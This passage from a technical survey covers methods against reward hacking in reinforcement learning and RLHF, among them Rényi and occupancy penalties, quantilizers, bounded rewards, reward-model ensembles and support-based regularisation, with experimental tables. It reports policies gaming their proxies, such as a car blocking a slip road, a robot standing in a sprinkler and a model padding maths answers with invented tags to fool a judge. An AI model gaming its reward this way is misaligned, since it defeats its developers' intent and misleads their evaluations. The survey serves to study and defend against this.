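Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by finding token sequences that it overrates, even when the text is nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards instead became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. The reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

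A tail heavier than a normal distribution's may still be light by Kwa and colleagues' definition, as an exponential tail is. The attack was also artificial, because the reward model received the answer's tokens without the prompt. The experiment still shows that testing a reward model on ordinary answers cannot establish how it scores an optimised policy's answers.

### Penalties between KL and a hard limit

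Zhang and colleagues compare the KL penalty with a family of stronger ones, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α is

D_α(π‖π₀) = log(Σ π(a)^α π₀(a)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. A higher order puts more weight on the actions whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

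The order of the divergence also changes the best policy. The KL-optimal policy weights outputs exponentially by reward. Under a limit on the divergence of order 2, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by r − t, where r is the reward and t is a threshold, and drops outputs that score below t. With t = 0, an output that scores 10,000 gets a multiplier 1,000 times that of an output that scores 10. Under KL with β = 1, the ratio would be e^9,990.

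Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They raised the size of a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept the sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the differences at the top. With the eighth power, scores of 1 and 3 become 1 and 6,561. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these rewards and evaluated it with a stronger reward model.

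With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off. The token attack showed the same contrast between the KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

These comparisons used a coefficient of 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger overall. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have stopped the policy before its decline, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the results are weaker evidence that the penalty's shape matters than they first appear.

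Zhang and colleagues also prove that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the average proxy reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards. For chi-squared divergence, a simple version of this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ σ√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. In the opening example σ is 10 and χ² is about 1, so the limit is about 10, which is what the policy gained. If σ is infinite, this inequality gives no protection. It also limits only the proxy reward, and a policy with a modest proxy reward can still have a poor true reward.

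### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Drawing conclusions about the true reward requires an assumption that connects it to the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, they may differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

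Their traffic example shows how this can happen. Self-driving cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is a short commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximise average speed stops its car on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it. The motorway traffic then flows freely, while the cars on the slip road never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary driving doesn't reveal the problem.

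Let G_proxy and G_true be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and action over time. The policy must also avoid any state or action that the reference policy never visits.

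For the proof, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy. Under the reference policy, this difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That mean is also G_proxy − rG_true, and rearranging gives the result.

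If r = 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with χ² = 1.25, its true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. With χ² = 4 and the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The bound can never exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is lower for weakly correlated proxies despite the division by r. With χ² = 1, this maximum is 0.5 for r = 0.8 and 0.1 for r = 0.2.

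Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Copying the reference policy gives a bound of zero, so the policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the reference, but it may not be any better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Developers also have to estimate r without being able to measure the true reward directly.

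*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation:

G_true ≥ rG_proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_proxy²).

In the example with χ² = 1.25, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.50. Policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five environments tested. The guarantee still depends on the correlation, and it fails if the policy reaches states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

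### Why occupancy matters

The usual KL penalty compares the new policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in each state. Over many steps, small differences in those probabilities can lead to very different states. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an irreversible mistake, and the new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only about 0.014 nats at each step before the mistake. But after 500 steps, the chance of having made the mistake is 39% under the reference policy and 99% under the new one.

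Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the proxy reward prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities but moved glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also proved that, for a broad class of penalties on differences in action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared divergence, a higher penalised score does not guarantee a higher true reward.

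The distinction disappears for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, because the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. It matters when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

### How ORPO works

No simple formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural-network policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a second network. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

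1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each visits.
2. Train a network, the discriminator, to tell which policy produced each recorded state and action. With equal amounts of data from both, its ideal output is d, the logarithm of the density ratio.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the current policy's data.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1) from the proxy reward for each of the current policy's recorded actions.
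5. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

When the current policy takes an action 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, e^d − 1 is 999. A KL version of the algorithm subtracts λd instead, and d is only 6.9 here. Both versions give a small bonus to an action that the current policy takes less often than the reference policy.

The exponential makes training unstable when the discriminator is wrong. The researchers therefore clip the adjustment and leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the χ² divergence. The clipping limit ranged from 0.1 in one environment to 10 billion in another. A low limit keeps training stable but weakens the penalty on the largest density ratios, and penalising those ratios is the main reason for using χ² divergence.

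### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested three environments besides traffic and glucose control. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out the political damage they cause. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The third environment was language-model training, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

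The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy penalties in the table compare states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
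| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the reference. The occupancy penalties did better than the action penalties in all four environments where the two differ, and the gap was largest for glucose. A policy trained directly on the true glucose reward scored −43.4, and the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of that policy's improvement over the reference.

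In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, since training on the true reward gave −2.65. A KL penalty on states alone did better there, at −10.24, so chi-squared divergence was not the best choice everywhere. Comparing occupancy instead of actions seems to have mattered more than the choice of divergence. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best coefficients, which a developer could not normally do.

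The language-model result is weak evidence that chi-squared divergence works better than KL. Chi-squared's advantage was 0.13 points, while the standard deviation across training runs was 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with chi-squared. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini judged the trained models' answers against the reference model's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of the five ended in reward hacking, so chi-squared's apparent gain in reliability comes mainly from that one run.

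### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter approach that limits the density ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes each one. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth. With q = 1, it copies the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser of proxy reward over the actions the reference policy takes.

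Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, which gives a limit on expected harm. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that the proxy leaves out, and let k be its average under the reference policy. Under the quantilizer, the average harm is

Σ π_q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)c(a) = k/q.

If the reference policy's hidden harm averages 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes an average hidden harm of at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

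No policy with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely, the average harm would exceed k/q if all the hidden harm came from that action. Any policy with the guarantee must therefore keep the density ratio at or below 1/q. Within that limit, a policy earns the most proxy reward by raising the density ratio of the best-scoring actions to 1/q, as the quantilizer does.

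In the opening example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take the rare action at most once in 10,000 attempts, which would add at most 1 point to the average reward. Yet its KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6, which is nearly 800 times that of the policy that took the action once in 1,000 attempts. A low KL divergence is therefore a poor sign of safety when the danger comes from one rare action.

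### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial, or at least that their benefits are limited. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails otherwise. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The average harm is zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm every time.

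Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games by training networks to imitate the recorded human play that had the highest proxy reward. In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than policies trained to maximise the proxy. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the Hopper game was substantially better than imitating all the recorded play. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, although Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated a true quantilizer, and they learned from a limited number of recordings.

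It is also hard to choose q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post by a participant in an alignment research programme, proposes deriving it from a limit on the proxy's average error under the reference policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average overestimate of at most 0.02. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2 and an average overestimate of at most 0.02/q. This guarantees a true reward of 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q, which peaks at 0.8 when q = 0.2. Copying the reference policy (q = 1) guarantees 0.48, while q = 0.01 gives no useful guarantee. A commenter pointed out that almost any penalty, including KL, is optimal for some set of possible reward errors, so the choice of penalty depends on which errors are realistic.

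A small q can also fail to help when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues study policies that, like a quantilizer, choose at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference policy's average, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from error.

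On long tasks, applying the limit at each step does not keep the whole plan within it. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely than under the reference policy. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this, but it makes sampling harder and rules out good plans that the reference policy would almost never produce. *Soft optimization* adds that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit because of this loss of ability, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximises the proxy without the limit.

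According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For single answers, a workable substitute is to draw n answers from the reference policy and pick at random among the k with the highest proxy scores. This makes no answer more than n/k times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling is the case k = 1, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its average proxy reward grows only as a power of log n for many heavy-tailed rewards. The drawback of sampling is the computation it requires, since imitating a quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes at least 1,000 draws per answer.

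## Limiting extreme or uncertain scores from a learned reward

Penalties on the density ratio leave the proxy's scores unchanged and limit how far a policy can move to raise them. Developers can also change the scores, either by flattening the top of the scale, so that an extreme score yields hardly more reward than a good one, or by subtracting a penalty where the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

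### Why the top scores are often the least reliable

Engineers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's lead. This loss is 0.007 for a lead of 5 points and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. Once a reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the data hardly affect how wide the margin is. For a policy that maximises the score, however, the step from 5 to 10 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 5.

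High scores also tend to come from unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected answers that a policy wrote during PPO training and classed an answer as unfamiliar if it had at least one token that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. They paired each answer with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as a larger gold model. It did so for 75.9% of the familiar answers but only 58.1% of the unfamiliar ones (guessing would give 50%). The share of unfamiliar answers grew during training.

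Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, converted reward scores into predicted probabilities of beating a reference answer and compared them with another language model's verdicts. The two were correlated up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, and more weakly above it. Policies trained on the raw score wrote some plainly bad answers. One answer to a request for aerospace slides contained phrases such as "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Another, to a request to compare the price of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean at length without comparing prices.

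### Flattening the top of the scale

Fu and colleagues' remedy is Preference As Reward (PAR). The reference policy writes M answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training subtracts each reference score from the score r of the policy's answer, applies the sigmoid, and averages the results:

R = (1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the predicted share of reference answers that the policy's answer would beat. An answer that scores 3, against references that score 0 and 4, gets (0.953 + 0.269)/2 = 0.61. With a single reference answer, each further point of score adds less:

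| Points above the reference | PAR reward | Gain from the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

Flattening also makes a weak KL penalty more effective at the top of the scale. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main experiments. At that value, one extra point of raw score multiplies the optimal policy's odds of an answer by e^200, however high the score already is. With PAR, going from 5 to 6 points above the reference multiplies the odds by only about 2.3. Going from 0 to 1 still multiplies them by e^46, so the policy is still pushed very strongly towards ordinary improvements. Because R never exceeds 1, it also cannot have a heavy tail.

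Limiting the reward also steadies PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward. Very large rewards make its predictions erratic, which makes the policy's updates erratic too. Fu and colleagues prove that if the reward at every token stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, which is too loose to be of much use. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit, because the score arrives only once, at the end of the answer, and a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

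In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. A language model then judged its answers against the starting model's, adjusting for length. The table shows some of the methods they compared.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
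| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score from one model that averages the weights of five | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward failed completely despite having a ceiling, perhaps because the ceiling rose with the policy's average score. Rescaling does not compress high scores, yet it came close to PAR. In a second pass through the data, however, the win rates for rescaling and weight averaging declined, while PAR's held up.

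The table compares the methods at a fixed point in training, which favours any method that delays the decline. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that it gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. They can also decide to stop when the reward levels off, without repeated outside evaluations.

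Results on a second dataset suggest that much of PAR's benefit comes through the critic. With PPO, which uses a critic, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter model fell to zero when trained on the raw score but stayed stable with PAR. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic and instead compares each answer with others to the same prompt. With GRPO, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from about 68% to 52% on the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate of 84% on the raw score and 81% with PAR.

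GRPO can also undo the flattening, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains two answers that score 5 and 6 points above the reference, their rewards become −1 and 1 whether or not they were flattened first.

PAR can favour the worse way of answering when high scores are correct. Suppose one way always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores level with it half the time and 6 points above it the other half. The second is better, averaging 3 points above the reference, but PAR gives it an average reward of 0.75 and the first 0.88. The sigmoid is also nearly flat for very low scores, where going from 5 points below the reference to 4 below adds only 0.011. A policy that starts much worse than the reference would therefore learn slowly, which is a good reason to start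 from the reference policy, as Fu and colleagues did.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A sigmoid treats all scores of the same height alike, whether the reward model's training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. To find out which scores are uncertain, developers can train several reward models, an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Three rules for combining their scores are common:

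- Mean: the average score.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Mean minus variance: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the score r of an answer as a random number with distribution p, such as an equal chance of each ensemble member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to lower the average score, but pays for the change in KL divergence. The answer's reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach for

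E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p).

To find it, let Q*(r) = p(r)e^(−r/β)/Z, with Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)]. The algebra that gave the best KL-penalised policy now turns the expression into −β log Z + β KL(Q‖Q*). This is lowest when Q equals Q*, so the reward is

−β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change p, so the reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst case. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

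Suppose four reward models score two answers. Answer A gets 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and answer B gets 4, 4, 4 and 0. Both have a mean of 3, but the variance is 0.25 for A and 3 for B.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Worst case | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 2.88 | 1.50 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 2 | 2.50 | −3.00 |
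| Full formula, β = 0.25 | 2.67 | 0.35 |

Every rule except the mean ranks A above B, which is correct if the fourth model's low score for B reflects a real fault. If that score is wrong, B deserves a 4 and the cautious rules have picked the worse answer. With λ = 2, the variance rule gives B a reward of −3, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

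Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so there is one fewer number to tune, though they note that the two could differ. If β were 0.005, as in Fu and colleagues' work, λ would be 100, and a variance of just 0.25 would lower an answer's score by 25 points.

Being cautious is itself an assumption. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian view and derive almost the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. With β = 1, it gives 3.12 to A and 3.72 to B. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show which rule trains better policies.

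### Staying close to the reward model's training data

Dai and colleagues test for familiarity directly. A standard reward model is a language model with its final layer, which predicts the next token, replaced by one that outputs a score. They keep both layers and train the next-token layer on the answers in the preference data. That layer then gives b(token | text), the probability of each token in data of that kind.

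During training, a token counts as unsupported if b is below 0.0001. The critic learns to assign a value of −15 to the text after such a token. This is lower than the value of any real continuation, so PPO makes the token less likely. Supported tokens keep their usual value. PARS similarly gives impossible robot actions the lowest possible value.

Unlike a KL penalty, the support test can allow a large increase in a word's probability. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 both in the preference data and under the reference policy, and the trained policy comes to use it 90% of the time. The log-ratio is log 900, or about 6.8, so a KL penalty discourages the change. The support test has no effect, because the word appears often enough in the data for the reward model to have learned about it.

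Dai and colleagues compared their support test with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a limit on the proxy score and two ensemble rules. They used a 7-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of three sizes and a larger gold model. The proxy score rose under nearly every method, but the gold score eventually fell under most of them. With the support test, the gold score ended highest and kept rising, even at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall for policies trained with various KL coefficients.

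In a further experiment, GPT-4o replaced the gold model. The final policy beat the initial model in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for a worst-case ensemble and 46.8% for plain PPO.

The method needs the preference data, which developers who use someone else's reward model may not have. It also relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar text, but in Dai and colleagues' own test the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the familiar answers.

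### Avoiding narrow peaks

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from a different sign of trouble. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, because real quality seldom changes so abruptly. Policies should therefore avoid narrow peaks in the score. The method maximises

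J − λ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward and ‖∇J‖ measures how steeply J changes as the policy network's parameters change. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. This makes each update slower, but writing the answers takes far longer than either version of the update.

The table compares the method to a KL penalty. The first three rows show win rates against reference answers to general instructions. The last two show accuracy on school mathematics, where another language model judged the answers during training.

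| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller mathematics policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. J became steeper as this began, so developers might use its steepness as a warning sign.

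The theory behind the method is less well supported than these results. It assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, but one wrong digit can make a mathematical answer incorrect. According to the paper, the penalty could also draw a policy towards a broad but wrong peak.

### Reducing the weight of fragile updates

In GRPO and similar algorithms, training makes an answer more likely if its score is above its group's average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage, A. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most damaging errors are those that give the advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces a bad answer.

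Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. A reward model typically ends by multiplying a list of internal features, h, by a list of weights, w. If w changes by a vector v, the advantage changes by v·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. The size of that change is at most ‖v‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. The sign therefore cannot flip until the change in the weights reaches

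Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the training is. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two answers both have an advantage of 2. If the first answer's features are 1 unit from the average, Δ is 2 and the advantage shrinks to 1.5. If the second answer's features are 8 units away, Δ is 0.25 and the advantage becomes −2, so training discourages an answer that scored well.

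The reversal also applies to negative advantages. An equally unusual answer with an advantage of −2 would end up with +2, so training would reinforce an answer that the reward model had scored below average.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with several earlier methods, using their own implementation of Dai and colleagues' support test. Each figure is the percentage of answers that a stronger judge preferred to a reference answer.

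| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO variant with KL penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Support test | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
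| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, although it only narrowly beat the KL-penalised baseline for the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries. It does not replace the KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while at 0.005 and 0.01, adding SignCert-PO to the KL penalty worked better than using the KL penalty alone.

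The support test did much worse here than in Dai and colleagues' experiments and underperformed the baseline on both larger summarisation models. Several of its results come from a single training run, and a rival team's implementation may not be the best version of the method. Even so, its advantage seems to depend on the setting.

### Hedging against regret

Robust optimisation chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward, which can make it too cautious. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's performance and that of the best policy under the same reward. They define the set of plausible rewards using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another.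 In the version they use for training, the scores for one prompt may change by a total of at most δ.

Suppose two answers score 3 and 2, and δ is 2. Standard robust optimisation gives each answer a probability of 50%, even though the first scores higher, because the adversary takes the 2 points from whichever answer the policy uses more. Minimising worst-case regret gives the first answer 75%. If the adversary adds 2 points to that answer, the scores become 5 and 2, the policy's expected score is 4.25 and the regret is 0.75. If it adds them to the other answer, the scores become 3 and 4, the expected score is 3.25 and the regret is again 0.75. The worst-case regret would be 1 if the policy always chose the first answer, and 1.5 if it split 50–50.

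In training, the method gives a bonus to answers with a high score but a low probability. This keeps the policy from settling on a single answer too early, but it could backfire by also rewarding rare answers that the reward model overrates.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the gold score peaked at 0.79 under standard robust optimisation, 1.20 under PPO, 1.27 under GRPO and 1.43 under regret minimisation. Regret minimisation has no KL penalty in its objective, but it increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows. These figures do not isolate the effect of replacing a KL penalty. They are also peak scores, which are weak evidence of how fast each policy declines afterwards.

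### When all the reward models are wrong together

An ensemble reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The average of K models then has an error variance of

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/K.

With s² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.625 for four models and 0.505 for a hundred. The variance among the models' scores reflects only the part they do not share, (1 − ρ)s², so a penalty on disagreement cannot account for the shared part.

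Such a penalty can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose four reward models give a good answer on an unusual subject scores of 4.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and all give a long, flattering and mistaken answer 3.2. The good answer has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3.2. Subtracting half the variance lowers it to 3.0 and leaves the bad answer at 3.2, so the bad answer now ranks first. It also ranks first under the worst-case rule, because its lowest score is 3.2 and the good answer's is 2.5.

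In Dai and colleagues' experiments, each ensemble had four reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under the variance rule, answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under plain PPO. All four models probably overrated long answers, but they did not agree completely, since the worst-case rule produced shorter answers. In Ono and colleagues' comparison, the variance rule did worse than the KL-penalised baseline on all four summary tasks. Their ensembles used smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, which may explain part of the gap, but larger ones did not help in the one setting tested.

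More varied ensembles should share fewer errors, but they cannot remove a bias in the human judgements. If the people who compared answers tended to choose the longer one, every model trained on their choices will probably learn to prefer longer answers. Most of the other methods would miss this bias too. Long answers are common in the preference data, so they pass the support test. Cutting one sentence changes the score only slightly, so there is no narrow peak for a gradient penalty to avoid. PAR limits how much a policy can gain from extra length, but still rewards length until the sigmoid levels off.

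Removing a known bias from the reward model can also be difficult. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, which trains one output to capture length and another to capture quality, then uses only the quality output. The resulting policy produced the longest answers of any method they tried, averaging 3,672 in length compared with 899 for the starting model, and never beat the starting model. Developers who know which feature a reward model overrates can instead leave the model unchanged and penalise that feature directly.

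## Penalties on length, forbidden actions and detected cheating in language models

A direct penalty on a known fault, such as padding, a destructive command or a faked test result, works better the more reliably a program can recognise that fault. Length is the easiest case, because a program can count tokens exactly. Any detector will miss some cheating, which makes cheating much harder to penalise.

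### Penalising unusually long successes

Limiting length is useful even when the reward is accurate, because every token costs money. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that an agent's attempt at one task averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens during training, and that generating attempts took 43.8% of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget.

A flat charge per token would fall hardest on tasks that need long solutions, which is why *MiMo-V2.6* penalises only unusually long successes, and only on prompts where enough attempts succeed. The policy makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the reference length, ℓ*, is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the successful ones. A successful attempt of length ℓ and reward R then receives

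R − X × [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ)/(s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ,

where clip(x, 0, 1) turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The attempt may exceed the reference length by a fraction δ at no cost. The deduction then grows until the excess reaches s, where it stops at its maximum, X. A larger γ makes the ramp start more gently.

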